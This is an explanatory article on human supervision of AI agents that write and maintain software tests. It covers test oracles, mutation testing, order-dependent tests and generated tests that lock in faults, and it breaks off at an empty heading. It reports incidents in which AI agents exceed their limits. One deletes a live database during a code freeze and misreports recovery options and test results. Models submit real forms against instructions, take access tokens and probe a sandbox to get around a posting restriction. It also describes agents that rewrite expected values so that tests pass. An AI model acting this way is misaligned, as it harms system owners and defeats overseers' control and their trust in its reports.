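# Human supervision of AI agents that write, run and maintain software tests

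## Software tests, test agents and what a supervisor does

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs to find out whether it behaves as it should. It accounts for a large part of the cost of software. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from 15% to 80% of a project's budget. Machines have run tests for decades, but people still did most of the work of writing them, deciding what they should check and repairing them when the program changed.

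AI agents have begun to take over that work as well. A test agent is an AI agent that pursues testing goals over time by generating, selecting, running and changing tests and producing evidence about the software. Its supervisor is the person responsible for the testing. In one experiment described in GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice*, an agent wrote more than 1,400 tests in 45 days. A person can read and judge a single test in a minute, but needs another way to decide what to rely on when an agent has written this many and keeps adding more.

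### One function and its tests

Consider a small function, `clamp`, which forces a number into a range. It takes a number `x` and two limits, `lo` and `hi`. If `x` lies between the limits, the function returns it unchanged; otherwise it returns the nearer limit. In the programming language Python it looks like this:

```
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    if x > hi:
        return hi
    if x < lo:
        return lo
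    return x
```

A test case pairs an input with an expected result. Here are three:

```
assert clamp(5, 0, 10) == 5
assert clamp(12, 0, 10) == 10
assert clamp(-4, 0, 10) == 0
```

The second line runs the function on 12, with limits 0 and 10, and compares the answer with 10. If the two differ, the test fails. A test suite is a collection of test cases that engineers run together.

Testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output is right. In most tests the oracle is the expected value, which somebody had to know was correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input the "test oracle problem". Where nothing automates that judgement, a person has to make it.

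Even for a function as simple as `clamp`, the judgement can be hard when the limits are in the wrong order. In *Towards Autonomous Testing Agents via Conversational Large Language Models*, Feldt, Kang and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-4 for tests of the `clamp` function in Julia, another programming language, and got 16 test cases. One of them expected an error message for `clamp(5, 7, 3)`, where the lower limit is above the upper one. The researchers read the tests and noticed nothing wrong, but when they ran them, that one failed because Julia returns 3. The other 15 passed. When told about the failure, the model apologised, explained with confidence that Julia behaves this way, and rewrote the test to expect 3.

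The Python version above also returns 3 for that input, but only because it checks the upper limit first. With the checks in the opposite order, it would return 7. The code alone doesn't establish which answer is right, or whether an error would be better. That has to come from a specification, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reading 3* explains as a description of a function's input and output behaviour, including any constraints on the inputs. A specification for `clamp` might require that `lo` never exceed `hi`. Feldt and colleagues thought the model's mistake was useful because it could have led a developer to decide that an error was more sensible. The rewritten test doesn't prompt a developer to consider this, because it passes for as long as the function's behaviour stays the same.

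A change in one part of a program can break another part. Regression testing means rerunning tests after a change to check that what used to work still works. Most teams have automated this through continuous integration, a service that builds the program and runs the tests whenever someone submits a change, then reports a pass or a failure. Changes usually arrive as pull requests, which are proposals to alter the shared code that colleagues can read line by line and discuss before anyone merges them. A deliberate change will often make old tests fail although nothing is broken, so someone has to update them. This upkeep can take a significant share of all testing effort over a project's life, according to *An Exploration of Agentic Information Fusion for Test Maintenance Prediction* (2026).

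### Coverage and mutation testing

The value of a passing suite depends on the faults it would have caught. The easiest way to estimate this is to measure coverage, the share of the program that the tests execute. Statement coverage counts the statements executed, while branch coverage counts the outcomes reached at each decision, so fully covering an `if` takes one test where its condition is true and one where it is false. The first `clamp` test alone executes three of the function's five statements. All three tests together reach 100% on both measures.

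Coverage shows that a line ran, but not that any test would fail if the line were wrong. Mutation testing checks this by planting small faults in the program, one at a time, and running the suite against each altered copy, or mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The alterations follow fixed patterns. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives a typical one, which changes `x==y` to `x!=y`. Running the three tests against five mutants of `clamp` gives the following results.

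| Original code | Mutant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `x > hi` | `x < hi` | Killed: `clamp(5, 0, 10)` now gives 10 |
| `return hi` | `return lo` | Killed: `clamp(12, 0, 10)` now gives 0 |
| `x < lo` | `x > lo` | Killed: `clamp(5, 0, 10)` now gives 0 |
| `x > hi` | `x > hi + 1` | Survives: all three tests still pass |
| `x < lo` | `x <= lo` | Equivalent: the answer is the same for every input |

The last mutant isn't a fault at all. When `x` equals `lo`, returning one or the other makes no difference, so no test could ever detect the change. Such equivalent mutants have to come out of the count:

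**mutation score = planted faults detected ÷ planted faults that are not equivalent to the original code**

The mutation score here is three out of four, or 75%, even though the suite has perfect coverage. A fourth test, `clamp(11, 0, 10) == 10`, kills the surviving mutant and raises the score to 100%. Equivalent mutants are hard to find in practice because no procedure can recognise them in every case.

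Researchers regard mutation testing more highly than coverage, but both look weak when language models write the code as well as the tests. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five models write programs for the tasks in four standard benchmarks and collected 73,785 faulty results. They discarded 43,272 that almost any test would expose, then kept only the hardest fault for each task, which left 6,066. They then drew random test suites from a large pool, each with the highest available score on one of the measures.

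The results depend on a distinction between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if it makes the faulty program's output differ from the correct program's. It detects the fault only if the test's expected value also differs from the faulty output, so that the test fails. Suites built for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults on average, those built for branch coverage 38.9%, and those built for mutation testing 32.2%. All three kinds detected around 1% to 2%. The tests often fed the program an input that made it go wrong but passed anyway. These faults are hard by construction, and well over half of the original collection was easy to catch, so the figures don't show that generated tests find nothing. Still, a supervisor who reads "100% branch coverage" in a pull request has learned very little about the faults that matter most.

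### Where the idea of a test agent came from

Researchers used software agents for testing long before language models. An agent in this older sense is a program that perceives its environment and acts in it with some independence. Kumaresen, Frasheri and Enoiu (2020), in *Agent-Based Software Testing*, searched three databases for such work and found 41 relevant papers, the earliest from 1999. The literature was thin, with 61% of the papers proposing methods that were never implemented and only four dealing with regression testing, where one might have expected agents to be most useful. According to the survey, the testing researcher Jeff Offutt called for tests with more self-determination and self-awareness in a 2016 keynote.

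Enoiu and Frasheri (2018), in *Test Agents*, took that idea quite literally. In ordinary regression testing the test cases are inert scripts, and one central system picks which of them to run, and in what order, from records such as past failures, running times and coverage. Enoiu and Frasheri listed the troubles of this arrangement in large projects: expensive scheduling, bad priorities, test cases that everyone has forgotten. Their remedy was to move the decisions into the test cases themselves. Each test would become an agent that works out when it should run, whether its purpose needs updating and when to deal with other tests. Enoiu and Frasheri's second *Test Agents* paper, from 2019, kept the same model, in which an agent is always in one of five states:

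- **Idle.** The agent has no commitments and will run its own task when the need arises.
- **Execute.** It runs its own task or one that another agent has passed to it, and considers before and afterwards whether it needs help.
- **Interact.** A request has come in from another agent, and it accepts or discards the request.
- **Regenerate.** The test case undergoes a redesign, with the help of a test engineer, after which the agent can return to Idle.
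- **Out of Order.** The agent has concluded that it can no longer serve its original purpose.

In a worked example, a code change means Agent A can no longer reach its goal of 100% branch coverage of a function, so it asks for assistance. Agent C discards the request because its own goal concerns a different requirement. Agent B accepts because covering the function fits its existing purpose, and it runs the missing test.

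Both papers set out a vision, and choosing a platform and simulating the agents were still next steps. The Regenerate state stands out in retrospect because agents could decide a great deal for themselves, but a person was involved when a test had to become a different test.

### What language models changed

In the early model, someone had to program the agent's decisions in advance, and the agent had no general way to read a changed function or a paragraph of requirements and write a sensible new test for it. Language models can do this. In 2023, Feldt and colleagues ranked the uses of language models in testing by how much the model does unprompted. The lowest level is code completion in an editor. The next is a single request with some context and examples, followed by a conversation like the one about `clamp`, in which the human still copies the tests out and runs them. Above that, the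 model can call testing tools under instruction. The highest level is testing agents with memory and planning, and a person gives these agents only high-level directions.

In 2023 the top level was mostly an aspiration. Feldt and colleagues said the main obstacles included weak planning and the models' inability to use tools on their own. Those obstacles have largely gone. Agents now usually combine a language model and its instructions with tools and some form of memory, and products built this way are in everyday use.

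Playwright, a widely used tool for testing web applications, comes with three test agents. A planner explores the application and writes a test plan in plain language, a generator turns the plan into executable tests, and a "healer" tries to repair tests that fail. The healer replays the failing steps, inspects the current page for an equivalent button or field, suggests a patch and runs the test again until it passes or a preset limit stops the loop. This loop is the Regenerate state with no test engineer involved. The healer outputs a passing test, or a skipped test if it judges that the application itself is broken.

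Other agents run on a schedule. The software company Elastic publishes one that runs weekly, looks for poorly tested code, adds tests, and removes or merges tests it classifies as redundant. According to Elastic's *Test Improver*, most runs end without any changes. In GitHub's 45-day experiment, an agent raised a project's test coverage from about 5% to nearly 100% for about $80 in model fees. It submitted small daily pull requests, which developers reviewed as they came. GitHub's framework for such agents gives them read-only access by default and requires a person to approve every pull request before it is merged.

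GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) lists an agent that studies test files every day and suggests improvements for other agents to carry out. The agent opened 19 issues, of which 13 led to merged pull requests. GitHub reports this as a "100%" merge rate, presumably leaving out the issues that led to no pull request. A merge shows that a reviewer accepted the change, not that the new tests would catch a fault. Coverage near 100% does not guarantee that either, given what Hamidi and colleagues found.

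Some research systems do report faults. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) describes TestAgent, a framework that divides the work among a planner, a generator and a reviewer and keeps what they learn in a persistent store. TestAgent found 154 real-world bugs, with 92.22% precision. But researchers have concentrated on measuring simpler uses. Of the 130 papers that Augusto and colleagues gathered up to the spring of 2025, 40 were about generating unit tests, which check small pieces of code such as `clamp`, and eight were about test agents.

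*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) updates Enoiu's earlier definition of a test agent to suit the new kind of agent. It defines a test agent as a program that works inside a testing workflow with full or partial autonomy. The agent can observe changes in the software and its testing environment, maintain explicit testing goals, generate, select or execute tests, and interact with people or other agents. It also produces evidence relevant to assurance, meaning the case that the software is fit for use. In the 2018 definition, the agent was a test case that could make some decisions itself. The 2026 definition is broad enough to include an agent that manages thousands of ordinary test cases.

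### A generated test and a test agent compared

Most people's experience of AI in testing is still one-shot. A developer gives a model some code, perhaps with documentation or an existing test as a guide, and the model returns a test. Many tools then check that the test compiles and runs, and feed any errors back to the model for another try. After that, the test stays the same until someone changes it. Enoiu's argument about supervision begins with the point that an agent, unlike a finished test, keeps acting after a reviewer has inspected it.

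| | One-shot generated test | Test agent |
|---|---|---|
| **What persists** | The test itself, as written. | The tests, the agent's goals, and any notes, settings or altered systems that earlier runs left behind. |
| **What can change without a request** | Nothing. | Tests can appear, change or disappear whenever a schedule or a code change sets the agent off. |
| **Who did the work** | One model, answering one person's request. | One agent or several, with parts of the task passed between them. |
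| **What the person sees** | The whole test, usually a few lines. | A pull request or a summary, which covers a selection of what the agent did. |
| **What must be reviewed** | The input and the expected result. | Those, plus the reasons for each change, what the agent removed or skipped, and whether its summary is accurate. |

The columns overlap somewhat. A developer who accepts one-shot tests every day for a year also ends up with a suite that nobody has read as a whole, but a person asked for each of those tests and presumably knew why.

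### The supervisor's three questions

Enoiu argues that the supervisor of a test agent must understand why the agent acted, which evidence it used, and when to challenge its results. The argument is conceptual, and Enoiu acknowledges that without case studies it remains a matter of interpretation. These questions are still much more concrete than the usual advice to keep a human in the loop, as the `clamp` example can show.

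Suppose a developer changes `clamp` so that it raises an error when the lower limit exceeds the upper. The suite still contains the test that GPT-4 corrected, which expects `clamp(5, 7, 3)` to return 3, so continuous integration reports a failure. Overnight, a test agent responds to the failure by changing the test to expect an error. It runs the suite and opens a pull request saying that it has updated one outdated test and that all tests pass. This message is true, but it would be equally true if the developer had made the change by accident and other parts of the program relied on getting 3.

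Asking why the agent acted means asking what triggered it and what goal it was pursuing. An agent trying to make the suite pass and an agent trying to check `clamp` against its specification could make the same one-line change, but only the second has tested anything. Asking what evidence the agent used is a narrower question. The agent may have read a revised specification or the developer's note on the change, or it may have run the new code and copied the output into the test as the expected result. In the last case, the test compares the program with its own output, so a pass gives no information about whether the change was right.

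The third question is the hardest to answer in general, because challenging everything would take as much work as testing by hand. Enoiu worries about overreliance, the habit of accepting an agent's output as evidence without the scrutiny its use requires. A tidy pull request with a plausible explanation encourages this habit. In the `clamp` case, the clear signal is that the agent changed an expected result just after the code stopped producing it. A supervisor needs to see that change, not just "all tests pass", to have a reason to check the specification or ask the developer before approving.

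## Actions that change the system and carry over between runs

The function `clamp` returns a number and changes nothing else, so its tests give the same results in any order and on any machine. Most commercial software has side effects. A web shop stores orders, creates accounts and sends messages, and its tests have to do some of those things to check them. A test agent usually makes more changes than a fixed suite, because it also explores the program, installs the tools it needs and tries out repairs.

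### What the agent leaves behind

An agent testing a program, such as the sign-up page of a web shop, works in a loop. It observes the program, chooses an action, carries it out and reads the result, which becomes part of its next observation.

| Step | What the agent does | What can remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Opens the page and reads the shop's settings | A session on the server, a cached copy of the page |
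| Choose | Plans to register a customer called Ana | A note in the agent's memory with Ana's name and password |
| Act | Installs a missing library, switches off the email check and submits the form | An installed package, a changed setting, an account and its database row |
| Read the result | Takes a screenshot and records a pass | Files, and a stored result that a later run may reuse |

All of this stays until something removes it, and later results can depend on it. While the email check is off, every later sign-up test passes without running it. Because of the new library, tests may pass on the agent's machine but fail on a colleague's. The agent's own notes are easier to overlook. If an engineer resets the database but not the notes, the agent may write its next test assuming that Ana still has an account.

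### Three tests in six orders

Here are three tests for the shop:

```
def test_a():
    assert register("ana", "pw1") == "created"

def test_b():
    assert login("ana", "pw1") == "welcome"

def test_c():
    assert login("stranger", "pw1") == "refused"
```

If the database starts empty, B can pass only if A has already run. A runs before B in three of the six possible orders of A, B and C. The last column of this table shows what happens if C also deletes every account when it finishes.

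| Order | B on a clean system | B if C deletes all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Passes | Passes |
| A, C, B | Passes | Fails |
| C, A, B | Passes | Passes |
| B, A, C | Fails | Fails |
| B, C, A | Fails | Fails |
| C, B, A | Fails | Fails |

Researchers call B a brittle test and A its state-setter. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) gives a real pair from react-testing-library, a package for testing web interfaces, in which the second test checks page content that exists only if the first has run. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) gives the example of a database connection that an earlier test has to set up. *A Generic Approach to Fix Test Flakiness in Real-World Projects* (2024) calls the version of C that deletes accounts a state-unsetter.

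A test can also pass alone but fail after another test has changed something they share. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) describes a case from the HTTP Request project. One test sets a field shared by all the tests to a custom component for opening connections, and doesn't reset it. A later test relies on the default component, so it fails unless a test that resets the field runs in between.

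So far each run has started clean, but suppose nobody empties the shop's database after the first run. On the second run, A fails because Ana's name is already taken, while B passes alone and in all six orders. An agent told to fix the failing test might make the common and sensible repair of having A register a new random name each time. All three tests then pass on the agent's machine. But no test creates Ana's account any more, so B now fails in every order on a clean system.

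The leftover account can also hide a fault. Suppose a later change stops the shop from saving new customers' passwords. The original tests, run in the order A, B, C on a clean system, would catch this because Ana couldn't log in. The repaired tests miss it on the agent's machine because A checks only that the shop reports a new account, and B logs in with the old one.

Always running A first works for a suite that always runs whole, but test agents select tests, and an agent that reruns only B after a change to the login page skips the step B needs. Trying every order isn't feasible, since even ten tests can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Running each test alone on a clean system is feasible and exposes every brittle test, but not the tests that fail only after a particular other test. For a suite of 1,400, about the size of the one in GitHub's experiment, trying each test after each other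 test would take 1,958,600 paired runs. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) deals with reducing the number of reruns by starting with the likeliest candidates.

A supervisor can therefore conclude little from "B passed" without knowing the version of the code, the starting state, everything that ran since then, and whether the agent actually ran B this time or reused a stored result. A more useful report would be "B passed on Tuesday's code, starting from an empty database, after A and nothing else, and fails when run alone." A log that the agent cannot edit is a better source for these facts than the agent's summary.

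### Damage outside the test environment

Engineers often deal with data left over from earlier runs by having the suite empty the database before it starts. This is harmless on a test copy, but the same command destroys customers' records if it runs on the live database. One address in a settings file may be all that determines which database it empties.

Instructions alone may not stop an agent from damaging a live system it can access. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a platform for building applications from descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes to live systems, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but the agent still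 had access to the database. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent also reportedly produced fabricated test results.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. The technology site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation would have mattered most, because it removes access that the freeze had only forbidden the agent to use.

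More recent cases involve stronger models and systems that belonged to other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups the behaviour of its Claude models into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

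The form submissions are the closest to testing work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission. It submitted several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

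On July 18, Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days later, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

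In the Replit deletion, Lemkin's agent was developing an application, and the models in Anthropic's report were in evaluations or doing internal work, so none of these cases involved a dedicated software-testing agent. They are also individual incidents, which don't show how often a test agent would do the same. But the conditions that made them possible are common in testing. An agent that tests websites spends much of its time filling in forms, and an instruction to "stop before the final submission" fails if the agent misjudges which page is final. Anderson also reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Test agents constantly meet obstacles like these, and their users often want them to keep trying.

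### Safeguards and their limits

The best remedy for leftovers is to start every run from a new copy of a fixed system image and throw the copy away at the end. If test B relies on something test A leaves behind, B would then fail whenever A had not run, and somebody would notice the dependency. The agent's notes, shared caches and any accounts it opened on outside services survive, because they are outside the copy. Tests on a clean system also miss some faults, such as an update that fails only on a database with ten years of untidy records, so a team may want to keep a second environment with old data.

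Cutting off an agent's access to live systems limits how far its mistakes can spread, but it can be hard to confirm that the access is closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

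A correctly closed environment may still have flaws that a persistent agent can find. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internal model built for very long tasks. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, the company had told the model to post its benchmark results only on Slack, an office messaging service. The benchmark's instructions called for posting on GitHub, and the model spent over an hour finding weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment around it, until it could post there. A supervisor should have someone try to reach the live systems from inside the environment before the agent starts and whenever the settings change.

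Narrow credentials help when some connection is unavoidable. An agent that only needs to read a database should get a login that can't write to it. Practice varies widely. In Register Spill's *Joy & Curiosity #105*, a developer at the software company Amp says its agent can do everything the developer can except write to the database. It can release software, send emails and grant customers credit. The limit protects the data, which a company can restore from a backup, but still lets the agent send emails, which can't be recalled. An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. In one of the October cases that Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's map page sends to every visitor's browser.

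Snapshots make it possible to return to an earlier state, provided the agent can't delete them. But restoring one removes wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. If a live shop goes back to last night's snapshot, it loses this morning's orders. Replit's rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. Such a rollback would also erase part of the evidence of what went wrong, so the logs need to be stored elsewhere.

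A spending limit is worth having because it stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, repeatedly renting machines or calling a model. But cost is a poor measure of harm, since deleting a database costs almost nothing.

A stop command works only if someone gives it in time, and people learned of the Philadelphia submission 72 days too late to stop it. Automatic stops are faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, for detecting attempts to escape a testing environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It catches only the behaviour it can detect, and a form submission that looks ordinary is hard to distinguish from the agent's assigned work. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change may also leave the database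 in a state that neither the old program nor the new one can use.

### Restarting a long job

An agent that works for two weeks will probably crash or lose its connection at some point. If it then starts over, it registers the same customers and sends the same messages a second time. Durable execution is a way of running programs that avoids most of this repetition. According to Fowler's summary in *Recent Changes* (2026), the system records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again, skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record.

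If the machine crashes after the shop has created Ana's account but before the system has saved the result, the system will try to create the account again when it restarts. This is why Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes retrying failed calls "at least once". The usual remedy is to give each request a unique number so that the receiving system can ignore duplicates, but this works only if that system checks the number.

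Prakash also warns that "durable is not the same as correct", which matters especially in testing. Suppose B passes on Monday, a developer changes the login code on Tuesday and the machine crashes on Wednesday. A restart that skips completed steps carries Monday's pass into the final results, although nobody has tested the new code. Durable execution can also conflict with fresh environments. If the record shows that the agent has registered Ana, the restart skips that step, but the new copy of the database doesn't include her. The team then has to restore a snapshot that matches the record or run the set-up steps again.

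### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions cannot be undone, whatever the team has recorded. Examples are sending an email or a tip to the police, and deleting data that has no backup. A team can withdraw a published software package, but not from the machines that have already downloaded it. It can change a leaked password so that the old one is useless, but a customer's leaked address stays known. A second action can sometimes make up for the first, such as a refund for a mistaken charge or a correction after a false message.

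*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this compensation and proposes a layer of software between the model and the systems it changes. The model proposes a change, and the layer checks it before committing it, with rollback or compensation available afterwards. The proposal is conceptual and has no measurements. The paper argues that better models would make bad proposals rarer but would not remove the need for such controls. This fits the incidents of 2026, which involved some of the strongest models available. Sending an email or publishing a package has to be checked beforehand, and these actions are the obvious candidates for a person's approval.

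## Where a generated test gets its expected result

A clean database and a complete log can show that a test ran and what the program returned, but not that the test's expected result was right. This is the oracle problem from the `clamp` example. A person who writes a test usually knows what the program is for, but a language model that sees only the code has to infer its purpose from that code, which may be wrong.

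### How a fault becomes the expected result

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of €100 or more, and a developer types `>` where the rule needs `>=`:

```
def total(amount):
    if amount > 100:
        return amount * 0.9
    return amount
```

A customer who spends exactly €100 now pays full price. A model that has to test this function sees a decision at 100 and sensibly picks 100 as an input. It then needs an expected result. It follows the code, finds that 100 isn't greater than 100, and writes:

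```
assert total(100) == 100
```

The test passes and covers a branch, so it goes into the suite. Months later a customer complains and the developer corrects the function, which now returns 90. The test fails, and the developer must work out whether the test or the new code is wrong. An agent instructed to keep the suite passing might put the fault back.

Showing a model faulty code makes its tests worse. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for standard benchmark tasks and kept only the faulty ones, preferring faults that were hard to expose. Tests that a model wrote from the task description in a fresh conversation detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the conversation already contained the faulty program. Both kinds of suite ran more than 95% of the lines, so coverage doesn't explain the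 gap. The most likely explanation is that the expected values were worse.

Adding the task description to a prompt that contained the code hardly helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests hardly helped either. Even a deliberately vague description worked better than the code on the one benchmark where Konstantinou and colleagues tried it. For this reason, Hamidi and colleagues kept faulty code out of the prompt when they had a model write expected results. But of the 20 assertion generators that Augusto and colleagues reviewed, 75% give the model the program under test, 30% a specification and 20% documentation.

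### How often generated tests enforce a fault

A test like `total(100) == 100` is fault-enforcing, meaning it passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody corrects the fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a model writes such tests for real projects. They took 145 merged pull requests from the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They generated 60,780 small faults in and around the changed functions, as in mutation testing. They dropped every fault that the project's own tests caught, because a team would probably have noticed it before merging. They also dropped any fault that a model couldn't detect in eight attempts, because it might have been an equivalent mutant.

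For each remaining fault, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the differences between them, but not the correct version. It had up to six rounds to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers then ran the resulting 16,416 tests on both the faulty and the correct code and sorted them into four classes.

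| Class | On faulty code | On correct code | Example | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | `total(100) == 90` | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | `total(100) == 100` | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | `total(50) == 50` | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | `total(200) == 190` | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

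In one case from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with the default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if the call raises that error.

The rule for keeping tests is partly responsible. Test generators usually accept a test only if it passes on the current code. If that code is faulty, a fault-revealing test fails, and the tool discards it or returns it to the model for repair. In the discount example, the model might first write the correct `total(100) == 90`, then change the 90 to 100 after receiving the function's actual output. GPT-4 changed its `clamp` test in the same way. The table contains fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that were still failing after six rounds. Among the passing tests, which an ordinary tool would keep, the fault-enforcing share rises to about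 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

One study suggests that tools should report a failing test as a possible fault in the program. This would save the valuable tests, but somebody would have to sort them from the invalid ones. In the study's data, only about one failing test in nine revealed the planted fault.

The researchers also followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests, planting the same fault again in each new version. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code. In almost all the other cases, a developer had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests ever began to detect their fault, all because of crashes after later changes. The tests persisted partly because nobody in the simulation was trying to correct anything. More worrying, the projects' own tests usually missed the fault. They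 caught it at some later point in 36% of the SciPy cases, 8% of the pandas cases and 6% of the Qiskit cases.

Faults also accumulated in a deliberately harsh simulation with up to 24 faults in one codebase at once. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them, while the projects' own suites definitely caught 14% to 30%.

All these percentages apply to changes that already contain a fault the existing tests missed. A test of correct code can't enforce a fault, so an ordinary generated suite should contain a smaller share of fault-enforcing tests than the 8% to 17% found here. Planted faults are also simpler than many real ones, and a stronger model might notice more of them. No one reviewed the tests, and a reviewer who knew the discount rule could have quickly rejected `total(100) == 100`. The exact rates are uncertain, with a 95% interval for SciPy of 8.4% to 26.2%. But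 fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by at least 3.5 to one in all three projects.

### Tests that run code but check little

The weak tests in the table all passed on both versions of the program. The test `total(50) == 50` is correct, but it can't detect a fault at 100. A test can check even less if it calls `total` and ignores the answer, or checks only that the answer is a number. A test can also calculate the expected price with the same mistaken rule as the program.

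Another way to miss the fault is to replace the faulty part during the test. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a payment service that would otherwise charge somebody's card. Suppose the shop has a function `checkout` that calls `total` and reports the charge:

```
def test_checkout():
    with patch("shop.total", return_value=90):
        assert checkout(100) == "Charged 90"
```

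Here `patch` swaps `total` for a mock that always returns 90. The test checks that `checkout` reports the amount it receives, but the discount rule never runs. The test therefore passes whether `total` uses `>` or `>=`, and it would pass with almost any other mistake inside `total`.

Agents seem to use mocks somewhat more than people do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) that developers and agents made in 2,168 code repositories in 2025. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. Part of this gap may come from differences between projects, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors in the same repository. In repositories where agents had made at least 50 commits, the typical share was 36% for agents and 28%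 for other contributors, a small effect by the usual statistical standard. Where agents had made fewer commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect.

The study counted mocks by looking for names containing words such as "mock", "fake" and "stub". It didn't examine whether each mock was justified or whether the tests missed any faults, so it doesn't answer the question in its title. Agents wrote some of the mocks because they were instructed to. The home automation project Home Assistant tells agents to mock external services, and it was among the repositories with the most agent-written mocks. A supervisor can also set such a rule, and can look for tests that mock the function they are supposed to check.

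Many tests that agents write while fixing a program contain few checks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 attempts by six models at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects. In the test files of the five models that wrote enough to compare, they counted 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions. Printing is a reasonable way for an agent to see what a program does, but a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong, so "the test script ran successfully" may mean only that nothing crashed.

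Chen and colleagues also found little sign that writing new test files helped the agents solve the problems. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed the instructions and reran four of them.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
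|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and they largely determine its cost. None of the changes in the number of solved problems was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, so its total didn't change.

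The results undermine the idea that an agent's patch is more likely to be right because the agent wrote many tests for it. They don't show that agents can skip testing, because agents told to write no new test files could still run the project's existing tests and try things out directly. Each model attempted each problem once per instruction, and the results are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi. The benchmark measures only whether the agent fixed the given problem, not whether its tests would catch later mistakes.

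### Other sources for the expected result

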